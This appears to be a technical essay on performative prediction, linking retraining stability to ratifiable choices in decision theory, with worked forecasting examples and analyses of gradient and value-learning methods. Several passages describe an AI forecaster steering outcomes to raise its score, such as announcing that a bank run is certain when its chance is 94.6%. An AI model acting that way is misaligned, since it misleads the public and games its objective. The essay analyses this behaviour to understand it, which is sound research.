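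When the slope is positive, the forecasts approach from one side, as in the table. When it is negative, they overshoot. In the earlier election example, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, and retraining from 0.9 gives forecasts of 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, which approach 0.6 from alternate sides. The rule is inconclusive when the slope is exactly 1 or −1. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate, but retraining from 0.9 gives 0.1, then 0.9 again, so the forecasts never get closer to 0.5.

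The slope rule applies near a single fixed point, whereas the condition on ρ applies to all models. In the bank-run example, the response function has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Full retraining therefore moves nearby forecasts toward 0.1 and 0.9 but away from 0.6. Forecasts that start at 0.59 fall to 0.1, and those that start at 0.61 rise to 0.9. The steepest slope is about 1.245, so ρ is above 1 and the theorem does not apply. Retraining still converges here, but a difference of two percentage points in the first forecast can change the bank's final chance of a run from 10% to 90%.

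Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, for models with many parameters, finding even an approximately stable one can become computationally intractable when ρ is only slightly above 1.

### Weaker assumptions

Some real responses violate the theorem's assumptions, however small their effects are. For example, when a school uses a cut-off to decide who gets extra help, students' chance of graduating can jump at the cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools. No finite sensitivity can describe a jump, so ρ is undefined.

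Farina and Perdomo get around this by considering mixtures, in which the developer picks a model at random each time one is needed. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture causes. They prove that a wide class of learning methods produces approximately stable mixtures, however people respond to the predictions. The methods only need to have "no regret", which means that in the long run their average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The developer then picks at random from all the models deployed during learning. This can require a great many deployments, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reduce the number.

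Other researchers keep the original framework and relax the condition on ρ. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) deals with data that only partly depend on the model. If a share α of the data is independent of the model, each round multiplies the distance by (1 − α)ρ instead of ρ. When α is a quarter, for example, ρ only has to be below about 1.33. But if the independent part changes over time, the stable model changes too.

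Khorsandi and colleagues train on the average of the last two datasets instead of only the latest one. In a related framework with a different measure of sensitivity, they report that this raises the threshold from 1 to about 1.155. Averaging helps when retraining overshoots. With f(p) = 1 − p, forecasts trained on only the latest data alternate between 0.9 and 0.1, but averaging gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.45, which spiral in towards 0.5. Averaging doesn't help near the bank's fixed point at 0.6, where the older data lie on the same side as the new.

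Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that are the sum of a stable signal, which the model cannot influence, and a multiple of the prediction. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the stable point for such outcomes. The crowdfunding example has this form. Its forecast fell by 0.25 in the first round, from 0.9 to 0.65, and by 0.125 in the second, so the multiple is 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. The stable signal is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.2, and the stable forecast is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The engineers could publish 0.4 without further retraining, provided that the outcome really does depend linearly on the forecast.

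Hardt's main result concerns much stronger feedback. Suppose a video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. People would watch a certain video for 2 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more. With plain retraining, the prediction grows without limit. Engineers can prevent this with regularization, here a penalty for large predictions added to the loss. If the penalty halves each new prediction, retraining converges to 4 minutes. But at that prediction people watch for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, so the prediction is stable only under the altered loss and is half the actual watch time. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, better videos still get higher predictions. That ranking may be enough for recommendations, but not for someone who wants to know a probability.

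The same analysis covers language models that learn partly from text written by earlier versions. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text, retraining multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and the real ones by λ, which is the slope in the slope rule. Even if 90% of the text is synthetic, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. The gap shrinks far more slowly if developers keep all the old data and add to it, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. With 10% real text in every addition, the same improvement would take billions of rounds. These calculations assume that each model fits its training data perfectly.

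### Tests on data

Most tests of the theory use real records but simulate how people respond to the predictor. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using a public credit dataset. The simulated applicants adjusted features such as their number of open credit lines, which improved their ratings without changing whether they would default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but failed to converge when they responded very strongly. Khorsandi and colleagues used similar data but simulated a different response. Averaging two datasets nearly halved the change in loss at each deployment, especially in the early rounds. Both results support the mathematics, but they cannot show how strongly real borrowers respond.

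More recent work is somewhat closer to practice. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a public employment service whose predictions help decide which job seekers get training, and so affect who finds work. It bounds how much worse a model tested in a few job centres could do nationwide, and illustrates the bounds with real data from the German service. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) includes experiments on systems that choose which language model should answer a query and keep learning from the results.

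One can test whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) calculate how many cases this takes in *Actions Have Consequences*. If one prediction leads to a 50% chance of the event and another to 60%, their formula gives about 190 cases for each prediction. If the chances are 50% and 51%, it gives about 19,000. In medicine or lending, giving that many people random predictions could be expensive or unethical.

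Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset collected to study this question, so they adapted one from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was negligible in size, and the test detected it in only about half of the random samples of 100,000.

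## Where stable predictions and ratifiable choices coincide

A ratifiable option is best on the supposition that one has decided on it, and a performatively stable model is best on the data that it caused. We can compare the two conditions exactly by changing one detail in the example of the newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. Suppose the depositors know the AI well enough to foresee what it will announce, and they decide whether to withdraw their money the day before the announcement. Then f(p) is the chance of a run given that the AI is going to announce p. The announcement is evidence about the run, just as taking one box is evidence about the million in Newcomb's problem, but it comes too late to cause or prevent a run.

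Skyrms's formula for causal ratifiability applies directly to this case. It averages the utility of an alternative over states that the agent cannot influence, using the probabilities that hold supposing her decision. The states here are a run and no run. Supposing that the AI announces p, a run has probability f(p), and the utility of announcing some other number p′ is the score that p′ would earn in each state. The average is therefore

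U(p′ | p) = S(p′, f(p)),

and p is ratifiable if S(p, f(p)) ≥ S(p′, f(p)) for every p′. Oesterheld and colleagues define a performatively stable forecast by the same inequality. For a whole model, the data take the place of the event and the loss takes the place of the score.

| Choosing an option | Publishing a forecast | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Forecast p | Model θ |
| State K | Whether the event happens | The data |
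| Probability of K, supposing A | f(p) | D(θ) |
| Utility of an alternative, supposing A | Score of p′ when the true chance is f(p) | Minus the loss of φ on the data from θ |
| A is ratifiable | p is performatively stable | θ is performatively stable |
| Evidential theory recommends A | p is performatively optimal | θ is performatively optimal |

Perdomo and colleagues call R(φ | θ) the "decoupled performative risk" because it separates the model that causes the data from the model under test. Jeffrey's idea depends on the same separation, between the decision an agent supposes she has made and the act she is evaluating. The match is less close for stable mixtures as *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* defines them, because that definition scores each model in the mixture only on the data that model caused, but scores any rival on the pooled data.

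### Stable forecasts are accurate forecasts

Whether a stable forecast must be accurate depends on the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper score, a forecast is stable if and only if it is a fixed point of f.

Suppose that p* is a fixed point, so f(p*) = p*. Honesty earns at least as much as any other report when the true chance is p*, so for every p,

S(p*, f(p*)) = S(p*, p*) ≥ S(p, p*) = S(p, f(p*)).

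A prediction p* is stable if it earns the highest expected score when the true chance is f(p*). Suppose p* is stable, and let q = f(p*). Under a strictly proper score, only q earns the highest expected score when the true chance is q, so p* = q = f(p*).

The second half of the proof fails if some lies have the same expected score as honesty, even if none has a higher one. For example, a forecaster might get one point for being on the right side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. In the election where the favourite's chance is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, any forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the favourite at least as likely to win as to lose. All of these forecasts are therefore stable under the one-point rule, although only 0.6 is accurate.

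Every continuous f has a fixed point, so the proof also shows that a forecaster facing a continuous response has at least one ratifiable forecast, provided that her influence is purely evidential. Agents who choose among a few separate acts may have no ratifiable act.

### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues restate the result as a game. One player chooses a forecast p and the other simultaneously chooses a belief q. The forecaster receives S(p, q), so she does best by matching the belief. The second player receives S(q, f(p)), so he does best by believing whatever is true given the forecast. In a Nash equilibrium both do their best, so p = q and q = f(p), which makes p a fixed point of f.

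Treutlein and Hudson instead give the second player a payoff of −½(f(p) − q)². This leaves the equilibria unchanged, as would any other payoff that peaks at q = f(p). They suggest thinking of the players as two parts of one AI system, one that makes predictions and one that keeps the system's beliefs up to date.

In the bank run, this game has three equilibria, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast of 1 is not an equilibrium, because the second player's best reply is f(1) = 0.946, and the forecaster would then move to 0.946. The second player's next replies are about 0.926 and then about 0.915, and both players approach 0.9. Full retraining from a forecast of 1 produces the same sequence.

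Both works briefly connect the game to Jeffrey. They describe an agent who follows causal decision theory, wants a high score, and believes that its forecast affects the score causally while f(p) depends on the forecast only "acausally". A ratifiable decision for this agent is a Nash equilibrium of the oracle game. The second player, like Newcomb's predictor earlier, aims only to be right about the agent.

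It matters that the players move simultaneously. If the forecaster moves first and the second player sees p before choosing, he will reply with f(p). She should therefore pick the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). That forecast is performatively optimal, and economists call the outcome of this kind of leader-follower game a Stackelberg equilibrium. Harper's small game shows the same difference. Its only Nash equilibrium is bottom and right, which gives Row a payoff of 2. If Row moved first and Column saw her move, she would play top, Column would reply with left, and she would get 3.

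Anagnostides and colleagues pair stable models with Nash equilibria and optimal models with Stackelberg equilibria in the same way. They use the pairing to show that the intractable cases are as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

The order of moves made no difference in Grunberg and Modigliani's setting because they were forecasting a price, and a correct price forecast has zero error, which no other forecast can beat. Accurate probability forecasts can score differently from one another, so a predictor that moves first can gain by choosing where the probability ends up.

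### The bank run in numbers

The table gives expected quadratic scores for the version in which the depositors act in advance. In each row, the AI has decided on one forecast, which fixes the chance of a run, and the entries are the scores for four possible announcements.

| Forecast decided on | Chance of a run | Announce 0.1 | Announce 0.6 | Announce 0.9 | Announce 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
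| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0.320 | −0.460 | −0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.520 | 0.340 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.460 | 0.640 | 0.820 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.534 | 0.658 | 0.894 | 0.892 |

As with Newcomb's problem, the ratifiability test compares figures within a row. In each of the top three rows, the forecast the AI decided on earns the most, so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all ratifiable. In the bottom row, 1 is not ratifiable, because an AI that had decided on it would earn slightly more with 0.9 and more still (0.898) with 0.946.

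Evidential theory compares the expected scores on the diagonal, where the AI announces the forecast it decided on. The highest is 0.892, for a forecast of 1, and no forecast outside the table beats it. Among forecasts below 0.6, the best is about 0.03, which scores roughly 0.844. An AI that maximised its expected score would therefore announce that a run was certain when its true chance was 94.6%. It would also choose the depositors' worst outcome to gain about 0.05 points.

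By the slope rule, retraining moves the newspaper's forecast towards 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it starts, and away from 0.6. A forecast of 0.6 still meets the definition of performative stability, because retraining on exactly the data it caused would return it, but in practice sampling error would soon push the newspaper away from it. The ratifiability test does not distinguish 0.6 from the other two ratifiable forecasts. It also gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, which is a standard objection to relying on it.

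### Evidence and effect

Real depositors read the newspaper before deciding whether to go to the bank. The forecast now causes or prevents the run, so the run is no longer a state outside the AI's influence. The first substitution into Skyrms's formula was legitimate only because the depositors had already acted. The AI cannot influence the function f, which describes how the depositors are disposed to respond to each possible forecast.

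If the AI knows f, supposing that it has decided on p tells it nothing new about those dispositions. It should then expect any alternative p′ to produce a run with probability f(p′), and

U(p′ | p) = S(p′, f(p′)),

whatever p is. Every row of the table becomes 0.820, 0.520, 0.820, 0.892. The only ratifiable forecast is 1, because it is the performatively optimal one. Causal and evidential theory now agree, and they agree on a forecast that is wrong.

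A misprint shows the difference between the two versions. Suppose the AI decides on 0.1 but the newspaper prints 0.9 by mistake. If the depositors acted the day before, based on their prediction of the AI's decision, the misprint does not affect them and the chance of a run stays at 0.1. If they respond to the printed number, the chance becomes 0.9. The misprint is the kind of slip between decision and act that Jeffrey's test requires, so his version gives the same two answers as Skyrms's. The decision screens off the printed number from the run if the depositors acted in advance, but not if they read the newspaper.

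Stability and ratifiability coincide for an agent that treats its influence on outcomes as evidence, but not for a causal agent that knows its forecast brings the outcome about. This complicates applying the match to deployed models, because Perdomo and colleagues define D(θ) causally, as the distribution that would result from intervening to set the model's parameters to θ.

There are also cases in between. Suppose that on the crowdfunding website, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, half of the forecast's influence comes from professional backers who foresee the number and commit their money before it appears, and half comes from people who read it. If the site has decided on p but publishes p′, the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.25p + 0.25p′. The only ratifiable forecast is then 0.3. If the site has decided to publish 0.3, the expected score of publishing p′ is 0.45 + 0.6p′ − p′², which is highest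 at p′ = 0.3. The true chance is 0.35, so the site understates it by five percentage points.

The ratifiable forecast would be 0.4, which is accurate, if there were only professional backers. It would fall to 0 once readers accounted for four fifths of the influence, and if there were only readers, the site would be wrong by 20 points.

### Data that already exist

The evidential description applies to a retraining step even though deployment is causal, because the engineers already have their data when they retrain. The fitting procedure holds θ fixed as the model that produced those data and compares R(φ | θ) across candidates φ, all within one row.

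The retraining procedure has an advantage over Newcomb's agent, who can't see inside the box. It can see its data, so it need not infer anything about them from its own choice. A single round of retraining can therefore return a model that fits the records but is unratifiable. When the crowdfunding site published 0.9, 65% of campaigns succeeded, so 0.65 was the best fit. But an engineer who knew only that retraining had settled down and would return 0.65 again would infer that the records came from a forecast of 0.65. Under that forecast 52.5% of campaigns succeed, so she would want to publish 0.525 instead. Only 0.4 passes this test, because 40% of campaigns succeed when the site publishes 0.4.

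The same engineers would face a different problem if the company paid them according to next year's score. The model they choose today causes next year's records, so a causal agent would compare R(φ | φ) across candidates and choose the performatively optimal one. The two cases differ only in whether the company scores the chosen model on existing records or on records the model will help produce. Researchers call training myopic if it improves a prediction against present data and gives no credit for changing future data. The match with ratifiability depends on this myopia.

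Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's performance in use into two parts that correspond to this difference. Learning improves the fit to current data, while steering changes the data so that the model does better. Suppose the newspaper currently publishes 0.9, its readers respond to what they read, and it considers switching to 1. If the chance of a run stayed at 0.9, the switch would lower the score from 0.82 to 0.80, so learning contributes a loss of 0.02. But the switch also raises the chance of a run to 0.946, which lifts the score of announcing 1 from 0.80 to 0.892. Steering therefore contributes 0.092, and the total gain is 0.072. A myopic retraining step is based only on the loss of 0.02, so it leaves the forecast at 0.9.

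Treutlein and Hudson point out that an AI trained on data from before it existed gains nothing during training by influencing outcomes, so it may learn to match its predictions to its beliefs and never learn to steer outcomes. How it would behave once its predictions can affect outcomes depends on how it learned to reason in training. They argue that if it takes its beliefs as given while choosing a prediction, then updates those beliefs on the prediction it has chosen, it can settle only at a fixed point.

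### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem for private beliefs. Epistemic decision theory treats a degree of belief, or credence, as something a person chooses in order to be accurate. In 2013 Hilary Greaves examined cases where the choice of credence affects what is true, or is evidence about it.

In one example, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to doubt that she will get the job, and Alice cannot hide what she thinks. If her credence is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The only fixed point is 0.5, which also has the highest expected quadratic score, so stability and optimality agree. In another example, Bob has to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence x. Every credence is a fixed point, but the expected score is x² + (1 − x)², which is highest at 0 and 1. If Bob cared only about accuracy,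 he would make himself certain, but would be indifferent between certainty of success and certainty of falling.

In Greaves's most troublesome case, Emily can raise her total accuracy by denying what she plainly sees. A child is playing in front of her. More children are waiting in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each child in the summerhouse will come out with probability 1 − x/2. With ten children in the summerhouse, her total is the sum of the quadratic scores for eleven beliefs. If she is certain of the child she sees, that belief scores 1. Each of the others then has a 0.5 chance of coming out, so a credence of 0.5 about each scores 0.5, and her total is 6. If she is certain that no child is in front of her, that belief scores −1, but all ten children are sure to come out, so her beliefs about them score 1 each and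 her total is 9. Denying what she sees gives the higher total whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

Emily's credence causes the children to come out, so a causal theory that counts total accuracy recommends the bribe, as an evidential one does. Greaves gives another case with almost the same numbers in which causal theory does not recommend it. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting what Charlie believes, and may already have scrambled some files that Charlie has since read. The chance that he scrambled them equals the credence he predicted Charlie would have in his guilt. If the files are intact, everything in them is true, and if he scrambled them, each statement has an even chance of being true.

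With ten statements, full belief in the colleague's guilt again goes with a total of 6 and full disbelief with 9, but this time Charlie cannot influence the files. If Charlie decides to disbelieve, the files are almost certainly intact, and believing in the colleague's guilt would raise the total from 9 to 11, so disbelief is unratifiable. If Charlie decides to believe, the files are almost certainly scrambled, and switching to disbelief would lower the total from 6 to 4, so Charlie should believe the evidence. Emily and Charlie face the same trade-off between one belief and ten others, and Charlie's belief is ratifiable only because the colleague has already acted.

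Greaves found that a variant of causal theory dealt well with most of the cases, though no theory gave the intuitive answer in all of them. In this "deliberational" variant, the agent keeps revising her opinions in light of what she is inclined to choose. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it would select Nash equilibria of the oracle game, provided that the forecast's link to the outcome is acausal. They add that Greaves's agents adopt beliefs they know to be wrong only when several propositions are involved, as with Emily and the children. Their own forecaster does something similar with one proposition, by announcing 1 when the chance of a run is 0.946. But a forecaster can announce one number and believe another, whereas Emily has to actually stop believing the child is there.

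### Scores that do not reward accuracy

Stable predictions correspond to ratifiable choices under any loss, because the negative of a loss can serve as a utility. However, a stable prediction is guaranteed to be accurate only if the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Under other losses, it can be very inaccurate.

Suppose the election forecaster's loss is the absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and 1 if the favourite wins, or 0 if the favourite loses. This loss is not proper. If the favourite's chance of winning is 0.6, an honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.4. In general, the best fit is 1 when the favourite is more likely to win than lose, and 0 when the favourite is more likely to lose.

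With f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the accurate forecast of 0.6 is therefore unstable, and retraining on its data would return 1. Announcing 1 lowers the favourite's chance to 0.4, so the next round returns 0, which raises the chance to 0.9 and brings back 1. The only stable forecast is 0.8, which gives the favourite a chance of 0.5, where every forecast has the same expected loss. An agent with this loss and purely evidential influence would find 0.8 ratifiable and 0.6 unratifiable, even though 0.8 is 30 percentage points too high.

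A proper score is not enough either if the model cannot express the right answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that machine learning, unlike the economics of the 1950s, does not assume that a perfect prediction is available to the forecaster. Suppose half the campaigns on the crowdfunding site are for films, with a chance of success of 0.1 + 0.5p, and half are for games, with a chance of 0.4 + 0.5p. If the site can publish a separate forecast for each kind, the stable forecasts are 0.2 for films and 0.8 for games, and both are accurate. If its model can produce only one number for all campaigns, the stable number is 0.5. Half the campaigns then succeed, so the forecast is right on average, but it is wrong by 15 points for every campaign, because 35% of the films succeed and 65% of the games. Compared with the separate forecasts, the single forecast also raises the films' chances and lowers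 the games'. Retraining the model on these results would return 0.5 again.

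## Which training methods settle on ratifiable predictions

Two training methods can use the same scoring rule and still settle on different forecasts, because only one of them rewards a forecast for changing the outcome. Full retraining is myopic, so it does not reward this influence. Most modern AI systems instead learn through many small adjustments, and the formula for the adjustment shows whether a method rewards steering the outcome.

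### Two gradients

For a yes/no event, let G(p) = S(p,p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast of p, and let g(p) be the slope of G at p. Every smooth, strictly proper score then has the form

S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)² and g(p) = 4p − 2. Setting q to 1 and then to 0 shows that g(p) = S(p,1) − S(p,0), so a forecaster who has announced p scores g(p) more if the event happens than if it does not.

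The derivative with respect to p shows which small change in the forecast would improve the score. If q stays constant, G(p) contributes g(p), and g(p)(q − p) contributes g′(p)(q − p) − g(p), where g′ is the slope of g. The two g(p) terms cancel. Substituting f(p) for q afterwards gives

g′(p)(f(p) − p).

Treutlein and Hudson derive this formula by putting a stop-gradient in front of f(p), so the software treats f(p) as a constant when it computes the update. For the quadratic score, g′ is 4 everywhere. The update raises the forecast if the event is more likely than announced, lowers it if less likely, and is zero at fixed points.

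Without the stop-gradient, f(p) changes along with p, and the derivative of the score becomes

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The added term is the forecaster's gain from the event multiplied by the rate at which a higher announced probability makes the event more likely. It rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome, and it is usually not zero at a fixed point.

On the crowdfunding site, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the accurate forecast is 0.4. The stop-gradient update there is 4 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0, so the forecast does not change. The full gradient adds the term g(0.4) × 0.5 = −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2. This term is negative because the site scores better when a campaign fails, and a lower forecast makes failure more likely. The full gradient is −0.2 at every forecast on this site, so a method that follows it will keep lowering the forecast until it reaches 0, the performative optimum.

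### Recorded outcomes and realised scores

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a model slightly after each example or small batch. Suppose the site publishes a forecast p for a campaign and, after the campaign ends, records z = 1 for success or z = 0 for failure. The training software then changes the forecast in proportion to g′(p)(z − p). This calculation treats z as fixed, even though another forecast might have changed it. The average of z is f(p), so the average adjustment is the stop-gradient update. At a forecast of 0.4, each success pushes the forecast up by 2.4 times the step size and each failure pushes it down by 1.6 times the step size, so the pushes balance if 40% of campaigns succeed.

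With policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, the system instead draws its forecast at random, receives a score, and makes forecasts that scored well more likely in future. Suppose the site publishes 0.35 for half of its campaigns and 0.45 for the rest. Both forecasts would score 0.515 on old records with a 40% success rate. But backers respond to the published forecasts, so 37.5% of the first group succeed and 42.5% of the second. The expected scores are then 0.53 and 0.51, and the system shifts towards 0.35. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy gradients on the realised score therefore lead to performatively optimal forecasts.

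Gradient descent and policy gradients can use the same scoring rule and the same stream of campaigns. Gradient descent uses the rule's formula to calculate how a slightly different forecast would have scored on the recorded outcome. Policy gradients test other forecasts by publishing them, so the scores also reflect how each forecast affects backers.

Some developers want the added term. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) gives the example of a seller who ignores how demand responds to price, raises prices because that looks profitable at current sales, and then loses customers. Its method estimates how each deployment shifts the data and includes that estimate in the update. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) notes that retraining alone cannot account for this shift because its data come only from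 the last deployment. Sellers set prices to influence the outcome, but a forecaster who chooses predictions for that purpose misleads the public.

### Small steps

Smaller adjustments can also reach stable forecasts that full retraining misses. Suppose a traffic service announces the probability p that a road will be jammed tomorrow, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is high. If the resulting probability of a jam is f(p) = max(0, 1 − 1.5p), a jam is certain at a forecast of 0 and impossible at two thirds or more. The only fixed point is 0.4.

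The table compares full retraining with gradient steps of size 0.05 on the quadratic score, assuming the service keeps each forecast in place long enough to learn the true frequency of jams.

| Round | Full retraining | Steps of size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.413 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.406 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.403 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.402 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.401 |

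Full retraining overshoots by more each time, until the forecast alternates between 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.05, each round changes the forecast by 0.05 × 4 × (f(p) − p), which moves it only a fifth of the way to f(p) and halves its distance from 0.4.

In general, if f has slope s at a fixed point p*, a small step of size α multiplies the distance to p* by about

1 − αg′(p*)(1 − s).

Here the multiplier is 1 − 0.05 × 4 × 2.5 = 0.5. Full retraining corresponds to a step of 0.25 on the quadratic score, which gives a multiplier of −1.5. If s is below 1, a small enough step always makes the multiplier a positive number below 1, however steeply f slopes downwards. Treutlein and Hudson prove that forecasts starting near such a fixed point then converge to it. But if s is above 1, the multiplier exceeds 1 for every step size. At the bank's fixed point of 0.6, where the slope is 1.225, steps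 of 0.05 increase a forecast's distance from the fixed point by 4.5% each round, and full retraining also moves forecasts away from it.

The general theory gives a stricter condition. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that gradient descent converges for suitable step sizes if ρ is below 1, but that for some problems with ρ of 1 or more, no step sizes work. The traffic forecast converges despite having a ρ of 1.5, because ρ measures how strongly the data respond but not in which direction. With a single published probability, small steps can correct any amount of overshooting.

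Chance also affects real training, because each campaign or day yields one outcome, not a frequency. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare "greedy deploy", which deploys the model after every data point, with "lazy deploy", which makes many updates between deployments. Both methods converge to the stable model if ρ is below 1 and the steps shrink on a suitable schedule. With greedy deploy, reducing the expected squared distance from the stable model to a hundredth of its value takes about a hundred times as many deployments and data points. If lazy deploy collects data in batches that grow with the square of the round number, the same improvement takes about ten times as many deployments but roughly a thousand times as much data. In their simulations, greedy deploy did better when the model had little effect on the data, and lazy deploy when the effect was strong.

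These guarantees assume a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks do not have. Without convexity, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), we can expect training to converge only approximately, to a point where the gradient is small. A model at such a point may not be ratifiable, because even if small changes would barely improve its fit to the data it caused, a very different model might fit that data much better.

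### Learning the value of actions

Reinforcement learning can also work by keeping a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward that each action brings. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally explores by trying another. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners where the reward depends on both the action taken and the learner's policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action.

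Their motivating example is a self-driving car. An engineer might have the car drive cautiously on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others, and find that caution prevents accidents and adds little travel time. If the manufacturer then makes every car cautious, other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off. Caution now adds more travel time than it did in the experiment, because the other drivers are responding to the policy.

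Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The learner takes only the opaque box with probability x, and otherwise takes both boxes. The predictor knows x and puts 10 in the opaque box with probability x, while the transparent box always holds 5. Taking only the opaque box therefore earns 10x on average, and taking both earns 10x + 5. Because taking both earns 5 more for every x, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking both. It then earns 5 per round, although always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

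Their main theorem generalises this result. If the learner eventually takes only the actions with the highest Q-values, and its Q-values become accurate if its policy settles down, then it can settle only on a policy under which every action it takes has the highest expected reward available, given that policy. Bell and colleagues call such a policy strongly ratifiable. They treat the policy as the agent's decision and the action drawn from it as the act, the distinction Jeffrey needed. Under any other policy, the learner would still be taking an action with a lower expected reward than some alternative, and accurate Q-values would make it switch.

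Exploration shows what happens when the agent does something other than what it has settled on, as slips between decision and act did in Jeffrey's test. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, because it may never discover that the other box would bring it 5 more.

### When value learning does not settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy. That policy may mix actions at random, however, and a learner may not reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. If surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which earns 5 on average. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher Q-value cannot settle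 on this policy. As its exploration fades, Death can predict it almost perfectly, and its average reward falls towards 0.

Softmax learners, which assign probabilities more gradually, can do better. They choose actions with higher Q-values more often, and favour them more strongly as training goes on. In simulations, Bell and colleagues changed the value of dying in Aleppo to 5. The ratifiable policy is then to choose Aleppo with probability two thirds, which also gives the highest average reward. Softmax learners reliably reached this policy if their preference for the better action grew slowly enough.

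They can still fail in other problems. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. A softmax learner close to that policy moves away from it on average, and they proved that a softmax learner almost surely never settles on any policy in this problem. They then simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. Learners that almost always took the action with the highest Q-value cycled through the three moves, and the cycles grew longer over time. The researchers conjecture that these cycles never end.

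### Responding to the act or to the policy

Treutlein and Hudson seem to reach the opposite conclusion about value learning. They imagine an oracle that publishes forecasts at random and learns a Q-value for each. The Q-value of p converges to S(p, f(p)), so the forecast with the highest Q-value is the performative optimum. In the bank-run example, this oracle would learn to announce 1.

The two results differ because the public responds to different things. On the crowdfunding site, backers read the number on each campaign's page. If the oracle tries a forecast of 0 for one campaign, that campaign's chance of success falls to 0.2, and the Q-value of 0 tends to 0.60. The Q-value of 0.4 tends to 0.52, so the oracle learns to announce 0.

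Suppose instead that backers ignore the individual forecasts and respond to the site's average forecast m, so that every campaign succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.5m. If m is 0.4, trying a forecast of 0 for one campaign leaves its chance of success at 0.4, so that forecast scores only 0.20, while a forecast of 0.4 scores 0.52. Value learning can now settle only on 0.4, as Bell and colleagues' theorem implies.

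Each trial forecast changes the outcome only if the public responds to that individual forecast, just as the newspaper's misprint changed the chance of a run only if depositors reacted to the printed number. The theorem holds whether the public responds to the individual forecast or to the policy, because the performative optimum is itself ratifiable when the announcement causes the outcome. But the forecast a value learner settles on is guaranteed to be accurate only if the public responds to the policy and not to the individual forecast.

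The same distinction applies to Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning if the predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. With the payoffs above and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6, so a value learner would take one box.

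A learner can also estimate a value for each whole policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy that evidential decision theory recommends, at least among the policies they consider.

| | Learner values each action | Learner values each policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome responds to the action | Performative optimum | Performative optimum |
| Outcome responds to the policy | Ratifiable policy with the action's effect excluded, if learning settles | Performative optimum |

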